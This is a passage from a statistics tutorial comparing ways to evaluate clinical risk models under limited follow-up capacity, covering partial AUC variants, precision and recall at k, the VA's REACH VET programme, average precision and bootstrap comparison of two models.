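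That paper also shows how easy it is to define partial AUC incorrectly. Its formula integrates ROC(t) from 0.8 to 1.0, which in the usual notation is the area under the curve at FPRs from 0.8 to 1.0. The clinic's models would score 0.187 and 0.194 out of a possible 0.2 by that formula and look almost equally good. But the area to the right of the curve at TPRs from 0.8 to 1 is 0.031 for Model A and 0.067 for Model B.

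Dividing those areas by 0.2 gives average specificities of 0.156 for Model A and 0.333 for Model B, against 0.10 for a random ranking. Model B's average is about twice Model A's, but this doesn't help a clinic with 100 places, because reaching a TPR of 0.80 requires flagging 380 people with Model B and 700 with Model A.

A TPR range is realistic only if the model can achieve the precision it requires. Finding a share u of P positives with k places requires a precision of uP/k. For the clinic, a TPR of 0.80 would require a precision of 80%, double what Model A achieves. If the clinic had 200 positives, a TPR of 0.80 would require 160 places, more than it has, so even a perfect ranking could not reach it. A high-TPR range makes sense for a service with limited follow-up only if it has many more places than positives and can accept low precision.

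Robin and colleagues' results for the blood marker S100β show how much the choice of axis can matter. At specificities of 90% or more, S100β had a partial area of 3.0%, almost the same as the 3.1% for WFNS (p = 0.8). At sensitivities of 90% or more, S100β had only 1.4%, compared with 4.3% for WFNS (p = 0.005). Robin and colleagues set the second result aside because they needed a specific test, but it would have been the relevant one for a test meant to rule out a poor outcome.

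Even when the same test does better under both restrictions, the strength of the evidence can differ. Hillis and Metz compared spin echo and cine magnetic resonance imaging for finding tears in the wall of the aorta, with five readers interpreting the scans.

| Measure | Spin echo | Cine | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUC | 0.952 | 0.911 | 0.14 |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0 to 0.10 | 0.848 | 0.740 | 0.04 |
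| Average specificity, TPR from 0.90 to 1 | 0.599 | 0.427 | 0.15 |

The gap was largest at high TPRs, but the estimates for individual readers were much less certain there. Someone who reported only the significant row would be describing performance at low false positive rates, regardless of what the scans were for.

Software that restricts only the FPR can still calculate the TPR version. If the analyst swaps the positive and negative labels and reverses the sign of every score, the new FPR is one minus the old TPR. Setting `max_fpr = 0.2` in scikit-learn then covers the original TPRs from 0.80 to 1. The standardised result is 0.531 for Model A and 0.630 for Model B.

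### Restricting both rates

Some tests must meet both a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR. The World Health Organization, for example, asks for a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70% in community screening for tuberculosis. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, proposed a measure for such cases because an FPR limit alone controls the TPR only indirectly. The two-way partial AUC is the area under the curve inside the rectangle at the top left of the ROC plot where both requirements hold. It is the probability that a random positive and a random negative are of the kinds hardest to separate, a low-scoring positive and a high-scoring negative, and that the positive still outranks the negative.

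Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC*, found a way to calculate it from areas that standard software already provides. With a minimum TPR of u and a maximum FPR of f,

two-way pAUC = pAUC(FPR ≤ f) + pAUC(TPR ≥ u) − [AUC − u(1 − f)]

The FPR-restricted and TPR-restricted areas overlap inside the rectangle of interest, so their sum counts the overlap twice. Together they cover everything under the curve except a block of height u and width 1 − f at the lower right. Subtracting this combined area from the sum leaves the overlap. The formula applies only if the curve enters the rectangle; otherwise the measure is zero.

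Suppose the clinic requires a TPR of at least 0.30 at an FPR of no more than 0.10:

Model A: 0.0270 + 0.3742 − (0.6667 − 0.27) = 0.0045

Model B: 0.0188 + 0.4639 − (0.7522 − 0.27) = 0.0005

The largest possible value is 0.07. Model A now scores about nine times as high as Model B, although its average TPR over the same FPRs is only 1.4 times as high. If the clinic raised the minimum TPR to 0.45, both models would score zero, and so would a random ranking. The measure is useful for comparing tests that pass a firm requirement, but it can't show how narrowly a test fails. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to set the limits when they design a study, balancing clinical needs against statistical reliability. Reliability is a concern in the clinic's example because Model A's score depends on about 12 positives and 45 negatives, and Model B's on about 4 and 20.

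Chaibub Neto and colleagues' newer formula is mainly a practical improvement. The original method compares every positive with every negative, and took more than 25 minutes on a simulated dataset of 100,000 people. The newer one took a small fraction of that time and tended to be less biased, especially in samples of 100. Speed matters because estimating the uncertainty of a comparison requires repeating the calculation on many resampled datasets.

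Rescaling the two-way area can create a different problem. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* (2024) divides this area by the area of the box that the curve spans inside the limits. The result equals an ordinary AUC calculated only for people whose scores lie between two cut-offs. Model A would score 0.75 and Model B 0.50, but the cut-offs would select a different small group of people under each model. That may be acceptable for discovering whether a marker works in some subgroup, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two models for the same clinic.

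A rectangle also doesn't fit a limit on follow-up capacity, which is a sloping line on the ROC plot. The partial VOROS of Ratigan and colleagues uses their feasible region instead. For a single operating point, it measures the area of the region where points would be worse, given the relative costs of the two kinds of error, rather than an area under the ROC curve. Because the region may be tiny, they also divide by its total area.

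### The loss of symmetry

Full AUC is symmetric between positives and negatives. Swapping the labels and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged, and it equals both the average TPR and the average specificity. Partial AUC lacks this symmetry because restricting the FPR range compares only some of the negatives with all the positives, while restricting the TPR range compares only some of the positives with all the negatives. Walter (2005), in *The partial area under the summary ROC curve*, listed this asymmetry among several disadvantages of partial AUC and concluded that full AUC was preferable on balance.

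Carrington and colleagues tried to restore the symmetry with the concordant partial AUC. For a section of the curve, they add half the area below it to half the area to its right. If an analyst divides the whole curve into sections, the sections' values add up to the full AUC. In one of their examples, three sections contributed 49.5%, 17.4% and 17.9% to an AUC of 84.8%. The measure can also be interpreted in terms of pairs, with half of it coming from comparing the section's negatives with all positives and half from comparing its positives with all negatives.

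This makes it a good way to explain where a model's full AUC comes from. It is less suitable for comparing models over a low FPR range, because two models with the same FPR limits usually cover different ranges of TPR. When the range starts at zero, the definition simplifies to

concordant pAUC = pAUC + ½(1 − f₂) × TPR(f₂)

The second term depends only on the TPR at the upper limit. For the clinic's range,

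Model A: 0.0270 + ½ × 0.90 × 0.421 = 0.217

Model B: 0.0188 + ½ × 0.90 × 0.343 = 0.173

Almost nine-tenths of each value comes from that second term. Over a narrow range of low FPRs, the measure is close to half the TPR at the most lenient threshold and hardly depends on performance at stricter thresholds.

The choice of version can change which model scores higher. Carrington and colleagues compared two classifiers, a neural network and a support vector machine, for predicting breast cancer recurrence. Over FPRs from 0 to 0.33, the neural network had the higher partial AUC, 21.6% to 21.3%. The support vector machine had the higher concordant partial AUC, 49.5% to 48.0%, because its TPR was higher at the end of the range. Carrington and colleagues treat the second result as the better guide. However, the ordinary partial AUC, which reflects the average TPR over the range, is closer to what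 a service needs if it would use every threshold in the range equally often.

The symmetry objection is also weaker when the task is asymmetric. The clinic acts only on the top of its list, so errors at the two ends have different consequences. A measure whose value stayed the same after swapping positives and negatives would not reflect this difference. Partial AUC over low FPRs does, but it does not measure how well the model separates people further down the list.

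Some of Walter's other objections don't depend on symmetry. In meta-analysis, where researchers combine several studies into one summary ROC curve, he found that partial AUC was rather sensitive to differences between the studies. It also made tests harder to compare, especially when the range was based on where the studies had data. The clinic avoids both problems by testing its models on the same 1,000 people over limits set in advance, but someone choosing between models from separate published evaluations does not.

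## Measures based on the number of people flagged

The clinic can count how many positives each model selects for the 100 available places. Measures based on that count don't require converting the number of places into an FPR, and at a single capacity they all rank the models in the same order.

### Precision, recall and lift at k

Suppose that P of the n people a model scores are positives, and that T of the k people flagged are positives. Precision at k is T/k and recall at k is T/P. Lift at k is precision at k divided by the prevalence, P/n. This equals T divided by the average number of positives among k people chosen at random. Drug-discovery researchers call lift the enrichment factor.

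| Measure at k = 100 | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | T/k | 40% | 30% |
| Recall | T/P | 40% | 30% |
| Lift | (T/k)/(P/n) | 4 | 3 |
| FPR | (k − T)/N | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Accuracy | (N − k + 2T)/n | 88% | 86% |

If two models flag the same number of people from the same cohort, then k, P, N and n are the same for both, and only T can differ. As T rises, precision, recall, lift and accuracy rise and the FPR falls, so the model that finds more positives is better on all five measures, and models that find equally many tie. The same holds for net benefit if false positives carry the same relative harm under both models. When the cutoff falls within a group of people with tied scores, T should be the average over random orderings of that group.

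These measures depend on both the number of people flagged and the cohort. If the clinic flagged 100 people with Model A and 200 with Model B, Model B would have higher recall (48% against 40%) but lower precision (24% against 40%). Lift is especially hard to compare across cohorts because its ceiling changes. Lift can't exceed the smaller of n/P and n/k. The ceiling is 10 for the clinic, but at most 2 in a cohort where half the people are positives.

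With k and the cohort fixed, the clinic will pick the same model whichever of these measures it uses, so the choice only affects how it explains the result. It can use precision to tell the nurses that 60 of their 100 follow-ups under Model A will go to people who don't have the outcome, and recall to tell the manager that the clinic will miss 60 of the 100 people who do. Accuracy is a poor choice for either audience because it makes the models look almost equal, and flagging nobody would score 90%.

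### A programme that flags one patient in a thousand

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a suicide-prevention programme called REACH VET, which flags a fixed fraction of patients, the 0.1% with the highest estimated risk of suicide. Each month a model estimates every VA patient's risk, and coordinators pass the names of the flagged patients to clinicians, who review their care and contact them. The programme began nationally in 2017 with a model that used 61 variables.

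Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied that model to records from five months of 2018 and counted outcomes over the following 30 days. The averages per month, with recall, lift and the precision ceiling worked out from their counts, were:

| | Death by suicide | Suicide attempt or death |
|---|---|---|
| Positives among 6,277,109 patients | 179 | 2,236 |
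| Positives among the 6,276 flagged | 3.4 | 324.8 |
| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Recall | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Lift | 19 | 145 |
| Highest possible precision | 2.9% | 36% |

The model looks impressive on lift for deaths alone and nearly useless on recall alone. The flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the average rate, but 98% of the deaths were among patients the model did not flag. Precision should be reported with its maximum possible value, because with 179 deaths in total and 6,276 patients flagged, even a perfect ranking would reach only 2.9%.

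The values in the second column depend on which outcomes count as positives. The same list of patients has much higher recall and lift when suicide attempts count as well as deaths, even though the developers trained the model to predict only deaths. A comparison of two suicide models therefore has to use the same outcome for both.

Any model would have an FPR between 0.00097 and 0.001 at this capacity, because there are far fewer positives than places. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the FPR about how well the programme's model performs, although ranking competing models by FPR would still put them in the right order.

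Harris and colleagues ranked all patients together, whereas the programme gives coordinators a list of the top 0.1% at each local facility, according to a presentation by McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Local lists therefore include some patients who would miss a national cut-off and leave out others who would make it.

Flagging a fixed fraction of patients doesn't keep the workload constant. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* puts the monthly list at about 6,800 patients in 2021, several hundred more than in 2018. Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that some coordinators have much larger caseloads than others, partly because facilities serve populations of different sizes. If staffing is what limits follow-up, k, the number of people flagged, should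 be based on the staffing at each facility.

In the same article, Ronald Kessler, a Harvard researcher who helped to refine the original model, describes an alternative he was studying. He said that applying a different model to recently hospitalised patients would reach three times as many of the people who die by suicide for the same money and effort. This compares recall at a fixed k. Scoring only hospitalised patients amounts to ranking everyone else last, so the two approaches can be compared as ways of selecting k people from the same population.

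The VA switched to version 2.0 in June 2025. The new model adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Critics had objected that the old model overlooked risks that mainly affect women. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, developed on the records of more than 7 million veterans. It reports better case identification and a greater concentration of risk at the top of the list, but its summary gives no figures that can be compared with the old model's.

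The programme needs to help the people it flags as well as find more positives. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, linked the programme to more completed appointments and fewer documented suicide attempts, but not to fewer deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and again found no association with suicide deaths. The hazard ratio at 24 months was 0.92, an 8% lower death rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

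### Cases followed and people needed to follow

In public health, recall at k is also called the proportion of cases followed, PCF(q). Pfeiffer and Gail, in *Two Criteria for Evaluating Risk Prediction Models*, define it as the share of future cases found among the fraction q of the population at highest risk. For the clinic, PCF(0.10) is 0.40 under Model A and 0.30 under Model B.

Their second criterion reverses the question. The proportion needed to follow up, PNF(p), is the fraction of the population that a programme must follow, starting from the highest risk, to include a share p of the cases. It suits a planner who has a target and has yet to decide how many staff to hire. For the clinic's 1,000 people, it gives these numbers:

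| Share of positives to find | People to follow, Model A | People to follow, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 156 |
| 50% | 250 | 212 |
| 80% | 700 | 380 |

Model A finds 40 positives with 100 places, and the clinic would need 56 more places to find as many with Model B. For targets above about 46%, the clinic would need fewer places with Model B.

Notation varies between papers. *Validation of the kidney failure risk equation for end-stage kidney disease* uses both criteria but denotes them PCF(p) and PNF(q).

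Pfeiffer and Gail also connect PCF to the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe how unequally a population shares its income. If the predicted risks are accurate, the expected number of cases in any group is the sum of its members' risks. PCF(q) is then the share of all risk that belongs to the top fraction q, much like the share of income that goes to the top 10% of earners. The Lorenz curve L(x) gives the share belonging to the lowest fraction x, so

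PCF(q) = 1 − L(1 − q)

This lets a planner estimate PCF before anyone knows the outcomes, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the predicted risks. Once the outcomes are known, counting the cases is safer.

### Averaging over an uncertain capacity

Both criteria have integrated versions for planners who are unsure of q or p. Integrated PCF is the area under the curve of TPR against q between two flagged fractions. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR, with all capacities in the range weighted equally. Integrated PNF does the same for a range of targets. For targets between 70% and 90% of positives, the clinic would need to follow an average of 700 people with Model A and about 444 with Model B.

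As the share of people flagged increases from zero to 10%, recall rises in a straight line from zero to 0.40 for Model A and 0.30 for Model B. Average recall over this range is therefore 0.20 for Model A and 0.15 for Model B. A random ranking would average 0.05, and a perfect ranking would average only 0.50 because the last positive would be in hundredth place.

That range includes capacities far below the 80 to 150 places the clinic realistically expects. Between 80 and 150 places, average recall is 0.40 for Model A and 0.32 for Model B. If every capacity in this narrower range is equally likely, the clinic can expect to find 40 positives a year with Model A and 32 with Model B.

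Widening the range until it covers the whole list leads back to AUC. Write π for prevalence. The flagged fraction is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, so a small step down the list changes it by

dq = π dTPR + (1 − π) dFPR

Multiplying by TPR and integrating over the whole list gives

∫ TPR dq = π ∫ TPR dTPR + (1 − π) ∫ TPR dFPR

The first integral on the right is ½, because TPR runs from 0 to 1, and the second is AUC. Therefore

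area under TPR against q = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC

For Model A this is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.667 = 0.650, and for Model B it is 0.727. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, give an equivalent formula for a curve of positives found against people flagged. Two models tested on the same people have the same π, so over the full range this area always ranks them as AUC does. The two rankings can differ only when the range is restricted.

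### People flagged or negatives flagged

Partial AUC over an FPR range also averages recall, but over the number of negatives flagged instead of the total number of people flagged, which integrated PCF uses. They differ because the ROC curve moves right only when a negative is flagged.

Partial AUC over an FPR range can weight capacities very differently from a measure based on the number of people flagged. If a model ranks all 100 positives above all 900 negatives, an FPR range of 0 to 0.10 covers capacities from 100 to 190 places. Smaller capacities get no weight because the FPR stays at zero until all the positives have been flagged.

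The two averages can also favour different models. Suppose the clinic were equally likely to have any number of places from 0 to 300. Average recall over the top 30% flagged is 0.378 for Model A and 0.369 for Model B, so Model A would find slightly more positives on average. Over FPRs from 0 to 0.30, however, the average TPR is 0.414 for Model A and 0.422 for Model B. At an FPR of 0.30, Model A flags about 325 people and Model B about 343, so the FPR range includes capacities above 300, where Model B does better.

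When capacity varies between known limits, a suitable measure is the area under the curve of TPR against q, weighted by how likely each capacity is. Partial AUC over FPR suits a programme that limits false positives directly. It is also easier to use when researchers have chosen the ratio of positives to negatives in the data, because changing that ratio shifts the curve of TPR against q but not the ROC curve.

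Precision and recall rank the models identically at each capacity k (the number of people flagged), but their averages over a range of capacities can rank the models differently. Precision divides by k, so its average gives more weight to small capacities, whereas average recall is proportional to the average number of positives found. Over capacities from 0 to 400, Model B has the higher average recall (0.463 against 0.425), while Model A has the higher average of precision at k (26.6% against 25.1%).

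### Partial AUC within the flagged group

In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) define a partial AUC over the top-scoring fraction of people. They argue that doctors screening for a disease with a rate of 3% can more easily decide to look at the top 10% of patients than choose a false positive rate. Their wider aim is to adjust risk scores so that positives in demographic group A are as likely to outrank negatives in group B as positives in B are to outrank negatives in A. The measure lets them do this for the highest scores only.

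This measure is the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative, given that both are in the top fraction. It excludes positives outside that fraction, so it does not reflect how many positives a model finds. In the clinic example, neither model orders people within its top 10%, so both score 0.5 if ties count as half, although one model's top 10% contains 40 positives and the other's contains 30. A model with a single positive in the top 100, ranked first, would score 1.

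Including the missed positives changes the result. Model A has 40 × 60 = 2,400 tied pairs in its top band, and each counts as half correct, giving 1,200. Dividing this by the product of all 100 positives and the 60 flagged negatives gives 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.15 for Model B.

The version in *FairPOT* could still help a service that uses the order of its flagged list, for example to call the highest-risk people first or offer them more intensive care. Such a service should also report recall at k.

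### Intervention Efficiency

Some models give only a yes or no for each person, and the number of people they flag may not match the number of places a service has. *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) proposes a measure for this case, called Intervention Efficiency. It is the expected number of positives reached using the model, divided by the expected number reached by choosing people at random. If the model flags too few people, the service fills its spare places at random from everyone else.

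Write γ for capacity as a fraction of the population, p for precision, r for recall and π for prevalence. The fraction of people the model flags is πr/p, and the fraction followed up because of the model is s, the smaller of γ and πr/p. Then

Intervention Efficiency = [sp + (γ − s)(π − sp)/(1 − s)] / (γπ)

The first term in the square brackets covers positives reached through the model, and the second covers those reached by chance. If the model flags enough people to fill every place, s equals γ and the formula reduces to p/π, which is the lift.

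The formula can understate the performance of a model that ranks people. Suppose the clinic used Model B as a yes/no classifier that flags the top two bands, 380 people with a precision of 21%. With 100 places, the formula gives 2.1, as if the nurses picked 100 of the 380 at random. If they took the 100 highest scores instead, the lift would be 3. The formula can also understate performance when there are spare places, because it treats them as filled at random. With 150 places and only the top band flagged, Model B's Intervention Efficiency is 2.26, but giving the spare places to the people with the next-highest scores would raise the lift to 2.60.

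Zhang and colleagues advise using the capacity of the place where the model will operate, even if the evaluation data come from elsewhere. They also advise estimating precision, recall and prevalence from the same people, since the three depend on one another.

### BEDROC and smooth weights

In drug screening, a computer ranks compounds by how likely they are to act on a target, and chemists test them from the top of the list down. The chemists may not know in advance where they will stop, so BEDROC (Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC) gives earlier ranks more weight without a sharp cut-off.

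A positive at position x, measured as a fraction of the way down the list, gets the weight exp(−λx), where λ controls how quickly the weights fall (drug-screening papers usually write it as α). W is the average weight over all positives, and rescaling it puts the worst possible ranking at 0 and the best at 1:

BEDROC = (W − W_min)/(W_max − W_min)

W also equals the average recall when capacity, the fraction of the list that can be flagged, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ and any draw above 1 is treated as flagging everyone. A common choice is λ = 20, which implies an average capacity of 5% of the list and puts 86% of the weight on the top 10%.

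| | Model A | Model B | Share of weight on the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEDROC, λ = 20 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 86% |
| BEDROC, λ = 5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 40% |

Changing λ reverses the order of the models, just as changing the range of a partial AUC can. BEDROC's smooth weights suit chemists who might stop early. The exponential distribution gives the smallest capacities the highest probability, but the clinic is much more likely to have 100 places than 20.

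### Average precision

Average precision is the usual summary of a ranked list in information retrieval, the study of search engines and similar systems. To calculate it, the analyst goes down the list, notes the precision at each positive, and averages those values over all the positives. In the notation of Su and colleagues' paper, it is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

average precision = ∫ precision dTPR

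A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores the prevalence. If tied people appear in random order, Model A scores about 0.251 and Model B 0.236. Software that treats each tied band as a single step gives 0.220 and 0.215, respectively.

Su and colleagues explain why average precision emphasises the top of the list by considering rankings whose precision starts at one level and later drops to a lower one. They call the initial precision "momentum" and the length of the list before the drop "stamina". A model can reach a given AUC through high momentum or high stamina. If AUC and average precision are both rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, average precision is approximately momentum times AUC. Of two models with this kind of ranking and the same AUC, the one with higher momentum therefore has the higher average precision.

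Model A has exactly this shape, with a precision of 40% over the top tenth of the list. The approximation gives it an average precision of 0.22 instead of 0.251 because Su and colleagues replace a logarithm with a straight line, which is accurate only when the high-precision part covers most of the list.

A clinic's staffing determines its cut-off, because its nurses can reach only a limited number of people. Partial AUC has been called "somewhat unsatisfying" because someone has to choose a cut-off, but in this case the clinic already has one. Average precision doesn't require a cut-off because it covers the whole ranked list, including people the nurses will never reach.

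It also depends on prevalence, because precision does. Suppose the two ROC curves stay the same while the ratio of positives to negatives changes:

| Prevalence | Average precision, A | Average precision, B | Recall in the top 10%, A | Recall in the top 10%, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.251 | 0.236 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.526 | 0.534 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

An average precision of 0.25 is well above chance when 10% of people are positives and below chance when 30% are, so values from different populations aren't comparable. Prevalence can also change which model scores higher. At 30% prevalence, Model B has the higher average precision, although Model A still finds more positives in the top tenth of the list.

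Researchers often recommend average precision, or the area under the precision-recall curve, for rare outcomes. AUC doesn't change with the ratio of positives to negatives, so scarce positives don't inflate it, although Zhang and colleagues repeat the common view that AUC can overestimate performance in that case. Because precision does depend on this ratio, a model with a high AUC can still have a precision too low for staff to accept. Precision at k would show this directly.

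Rarity alone is therefore no reason to prefer average precision. In the 1% row of the table, where 100 of 10,000 people are positive, Model A has the higher average precision and Model B has the higher AUC. For a screening service with 3,500 places, Model B is the better choice because it would find 80 positives, compared with 58 for Model A. With 1,000 places, Model A would be better, finding 42 positives to Model B's 34. The outcome is equally rare in both cases, so the number of places determines which model finds more positives.

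## Estimating the difference between two models and its uncertainty

Model A's lead of 40 positives to 30 comes from one year's records. Another year's patients would give different numbers, so the clinic needs to know how much of the lead could be due to chance. This requires estimating the difference between the models and how much it would vary from one sample of patients to the next.

### Counting pairs

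Suppose four positives score 9.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 3.5, and ten negatives score 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0. Over FPRs from 0 to 0.2, only the two highest-scoring negatives count, because they make up 20% of the ten. One positive outranks the negative at 9, and two outrank the negative at 8. That makes 3 winning pairs out of 4 × 10 = 40:

pAUC(0, 0.2) = 3/40 = 0.075

Dividing the partial AUC by the width of the range gives an average TPR of 0.375. The full AUC uses every negative. The four positives outrank 10, 9, 7 and 4 negatives, so 30 of the 40 pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 0.75.

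Dodd and Pepe proposed this estimator. It is nonparametric, meaning that it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. A faster way to compute it is to find the share of positives that score above each negative in the range, then divide the sum of these shares by the total number of negatives. Here that gives (1/4 + 2/4)/10 = 0.075, as before. This method is useful in large datasets, where comparing every pair is slow.

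Mistakes tend to happen at the edge of the range. Exactly two negatives score above 7, so 7 is the cut-off for an FPR of 0.2, and the negative who scores 7 should not count. Chaibub Neto and colleagues write the pair-counting formula with scores "at or above" the cut-off. Taken literally, their formula includes that negative, which adds two winning pairs and gives 0.125 instead of 0.075. The error would be slight with 900 negatives, but a small dataset like this one is a good way to check how a program handles scores at the cut-off.

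The limit may also fall partway through a negative. For example, an upper limit of 0.15 covers one and a half of the ten negatives. Counting only whole negatives would give 0.025 without the second negative or 0.075 with it. The pROC package instead cuts the curve at the limit and keeps the part to the left, which gives 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.05.

Tied scores at the cut-off cause a similar problem. If the positive at 8.5 and the negatives at 8 and 7 had all been rounded to 8, the partial AUC up to 0.2 would be 0.075 with the positive placed first in the tied group and 0.05 with the positive placed last. Drawing the ROC curve as a straight line across the tie gives 0.056. A program that leaves people with tied scores in file order will favour a model with many ties if the file lists the positives first.

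### Fitting a smooth curve instead

The main alternative is to fit a binormal curve and calculate the area under that. The simplest way is to treat both groups' scores as normally distributed and to work out the curve's two parameters from the means and standard deviations:

a = (mean of positives − mean of negatives) / SD of positives

b = SD of negatives / SD of positives

For the 14 people above, a is 0.94 and b is 1.14. The fitted curve has a full AUC of 0.733, close to the 0.75 from counting pairs, but its partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.2 is 0.057, 24% below the counted value. Errors in the curve's shape can cancel out over the full FPR range and still be large in part of it.

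Other methods fit the binormal curve to the ranks of the scores, which requires only that some rescaling would make the scores in both groups normally distributed. Dodd and Pepe tested two such methods, one by Metz and colleagues and one by Pepe, on 1,000 datasets simulated from a population that breaks even this assumption. Each dataset had 200 people per group. In the population, 30% of positives had very high scores, and the other 70% had the same score distribution as negatives. A test that detects only one subtype of a disease would behave like this, and Model A, with its one informative band, is fairly similar.

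| Bias in the estimated area | FPR 0 to 0.05 | FPR 0 to 0.20 | Full AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pairs | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Binormal, Metz's rank method | −22% | 5% | 4% |
| Binormal, Pepe's rank method | −81% | −41% | −2% |
| Normal distributions fitted to the scores | 46% | 49% | 9% |

All four methods do reasonably well on full AUC, which helps explain the binormal model's reputation for robustness. Three of them are badly wrong over the strictest thresholds. Fitting Pepe's curve only to the range of interest reduced the bias to −18% for FPRs up to 0.05, but left it at −40% for FPRs up to 0.20.

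Counting pairs also did well when the scores were normally distributed. Dodd and Pepe ran simulations with four FPR ranges and six combinations of group sizes, from 50 people in each group to 100 in one and 300 in the other. The largest bias was 4.3%, for 50 people per group and FPRs from 0 to 0.1. With 100 per group, it fell to 1.5%.

The nonparametric estimator, which counts pairs, loses some efficiency, meaning that its estimate varies more from sample to sample than the best possible one would. For full AUC the loss is small, with a relative efficiency of 0.94 against the method that correctly assumes normal scores. The loss grows as the range narrows, but the estimator was about as efficient as the rank-based binormal methods once the range extended beyond an FPR of 0.1. Dodd and Pepe recommend the nonparametric estimator, which seems reasonable for comparing risk models because nobody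 knows in advance that both models' curves will be binormal.

A smooth curve may still help when a score has only a few possible values, because joining a few points with straight lines tends to underestimate the area. Robin and colleagues tried three kinds of smoothing on the WFNS scale, a neurological grading scale used in their study of brain haemorrhage. Binormal smoothing raised the full AUC by 2.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Fitting normal distributions lowered it by 5.1 points (p = 0.0006), because WFNS grades are not normally distributed.

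### Resampling the same people for both models

Dodd and Pepe advise using the bootstrap to measure uncertainty. The bootstrap imitates the drawing of new samples by drawing repeatedly from the people already in the data. When both models have scored the same people, the comparison is paired, and the procedure has to keep it that way:

1. Draw 1,000 people at random from the clinic's 1,000, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. Each person brings along their outcome and both models' scores.
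2. Find each model's cut-off afresh in this new sample, whether that is the score of the hundredth person or the score at the upper FPR limit.
3. Calculate the chosen measure for each model and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the differences as the standard error of the original difference. Alternatively, take the range that contains the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

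Dividing the original difference by its standard error gives z, and a z beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The pROC package estimates the standard error from 2,000 bootstrap resamples by default. Robin and colleagues found that 2,000 resamples reliably give only the first significant digit of a confidence limit, and that 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second. The test by DeLong and colleagues needs no resampling, but it covers only full AUC. Some tests for partial AUC also avoid resampling, including one that Wieand and colleagues published in 1989. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues developed another in *A non-parametric method for the comparison of partial areas under ROC curves* and applied it to large health care datasets.

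Analysts sometimes skip the second step and keep the original cut-off scores, which can make the estimate more variable. In Dodd and Pepe's simulations with 50 people per group and FPRs from 0 to 0.1, the estimate varied almost twice as much when they fixed the cut-off at its true value as when they estimated it from each sample. They call this surprising and say the reason is unclear. A likely explanation is that an estimated cut-off always leaves 10% of the negatives above it, while the number above a fixed cut-off changes from sample to sample. With 50 negatives, a true 10% cut-off might have two above it in one sample and eight in the next, and the area rises and falls with that number.

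The bootstrap can also overestimate uncertainty. For FPRs from 0.1 to 0.2 with 50 people per group, the average bootstrap standard error was 58% above the true one, and the 95% intervals contained the true area almost every time. With 100 people in one group and 300 in the other, the standard error was only 4% too high. A clinic with few patients that uses a range starting above zero, such as 0.067 to 0.125, will therefore probably get intervals that are somewhat too wide.

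By default, pROC resamples positives and negatives separately, so every resample has the same number of each as the original data. This is right when researchers chose those numbers. The clinic took everyone on its list, and its 100 positives might be 90 or 115 next year, so it should resample people regardless of outcome. Mahabadi (2025) makes the same distinction for full AUC and derives confidence intervals for studies that control only the total sample size. If some patients appear more than once in the records, the clinic should resample patients, not visits, because one patient's visits tend to resemble each other.

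These intervals are often wide. With 141 patients, for example, the 95% interval for the average TPR of WFNS at FPRs up to 0.10 ran from 16% to 50%.

Sometimes the difference between two models depends on the patient. Dodd and Pepe handle this with a regression on the partial AUC odds, which is the average TPR in the range divided by one minus the average TPR. They compared two versions of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test in 240 men who were later diagnosed with prostate cancer and 237 who were not, over FPRs from 0 to 0.4. For blood taken at the time of diagnosis, the odds for total PSA were 2.67 times those for the ratio of free to total PSA, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 7.7. For blood taken four years earlier, the estimate was 1.4. The same method could show a clinic whether one model outperforms another only in patients who are about to fall ill. Because each person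 appears in many pairs, the standard errors from ordinary logistic regression software are wrong, so this method also needs the bootstrap.

### A quick check at fixed capacity

When both models flag the same number of people, a rough test needs only two numbers. Positives whom both models find, or both miss, add nothing to the difference. What matters is how many positives Model A alone finds (a) and how many Model B alone finds (b):

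z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

This is McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results. The totals of 40 and 30 give a − b = 10 but not the value of a + b, because the two lists may overlap a lot or not at all.

| Found by both | A alone | B alone | z | Approximate 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
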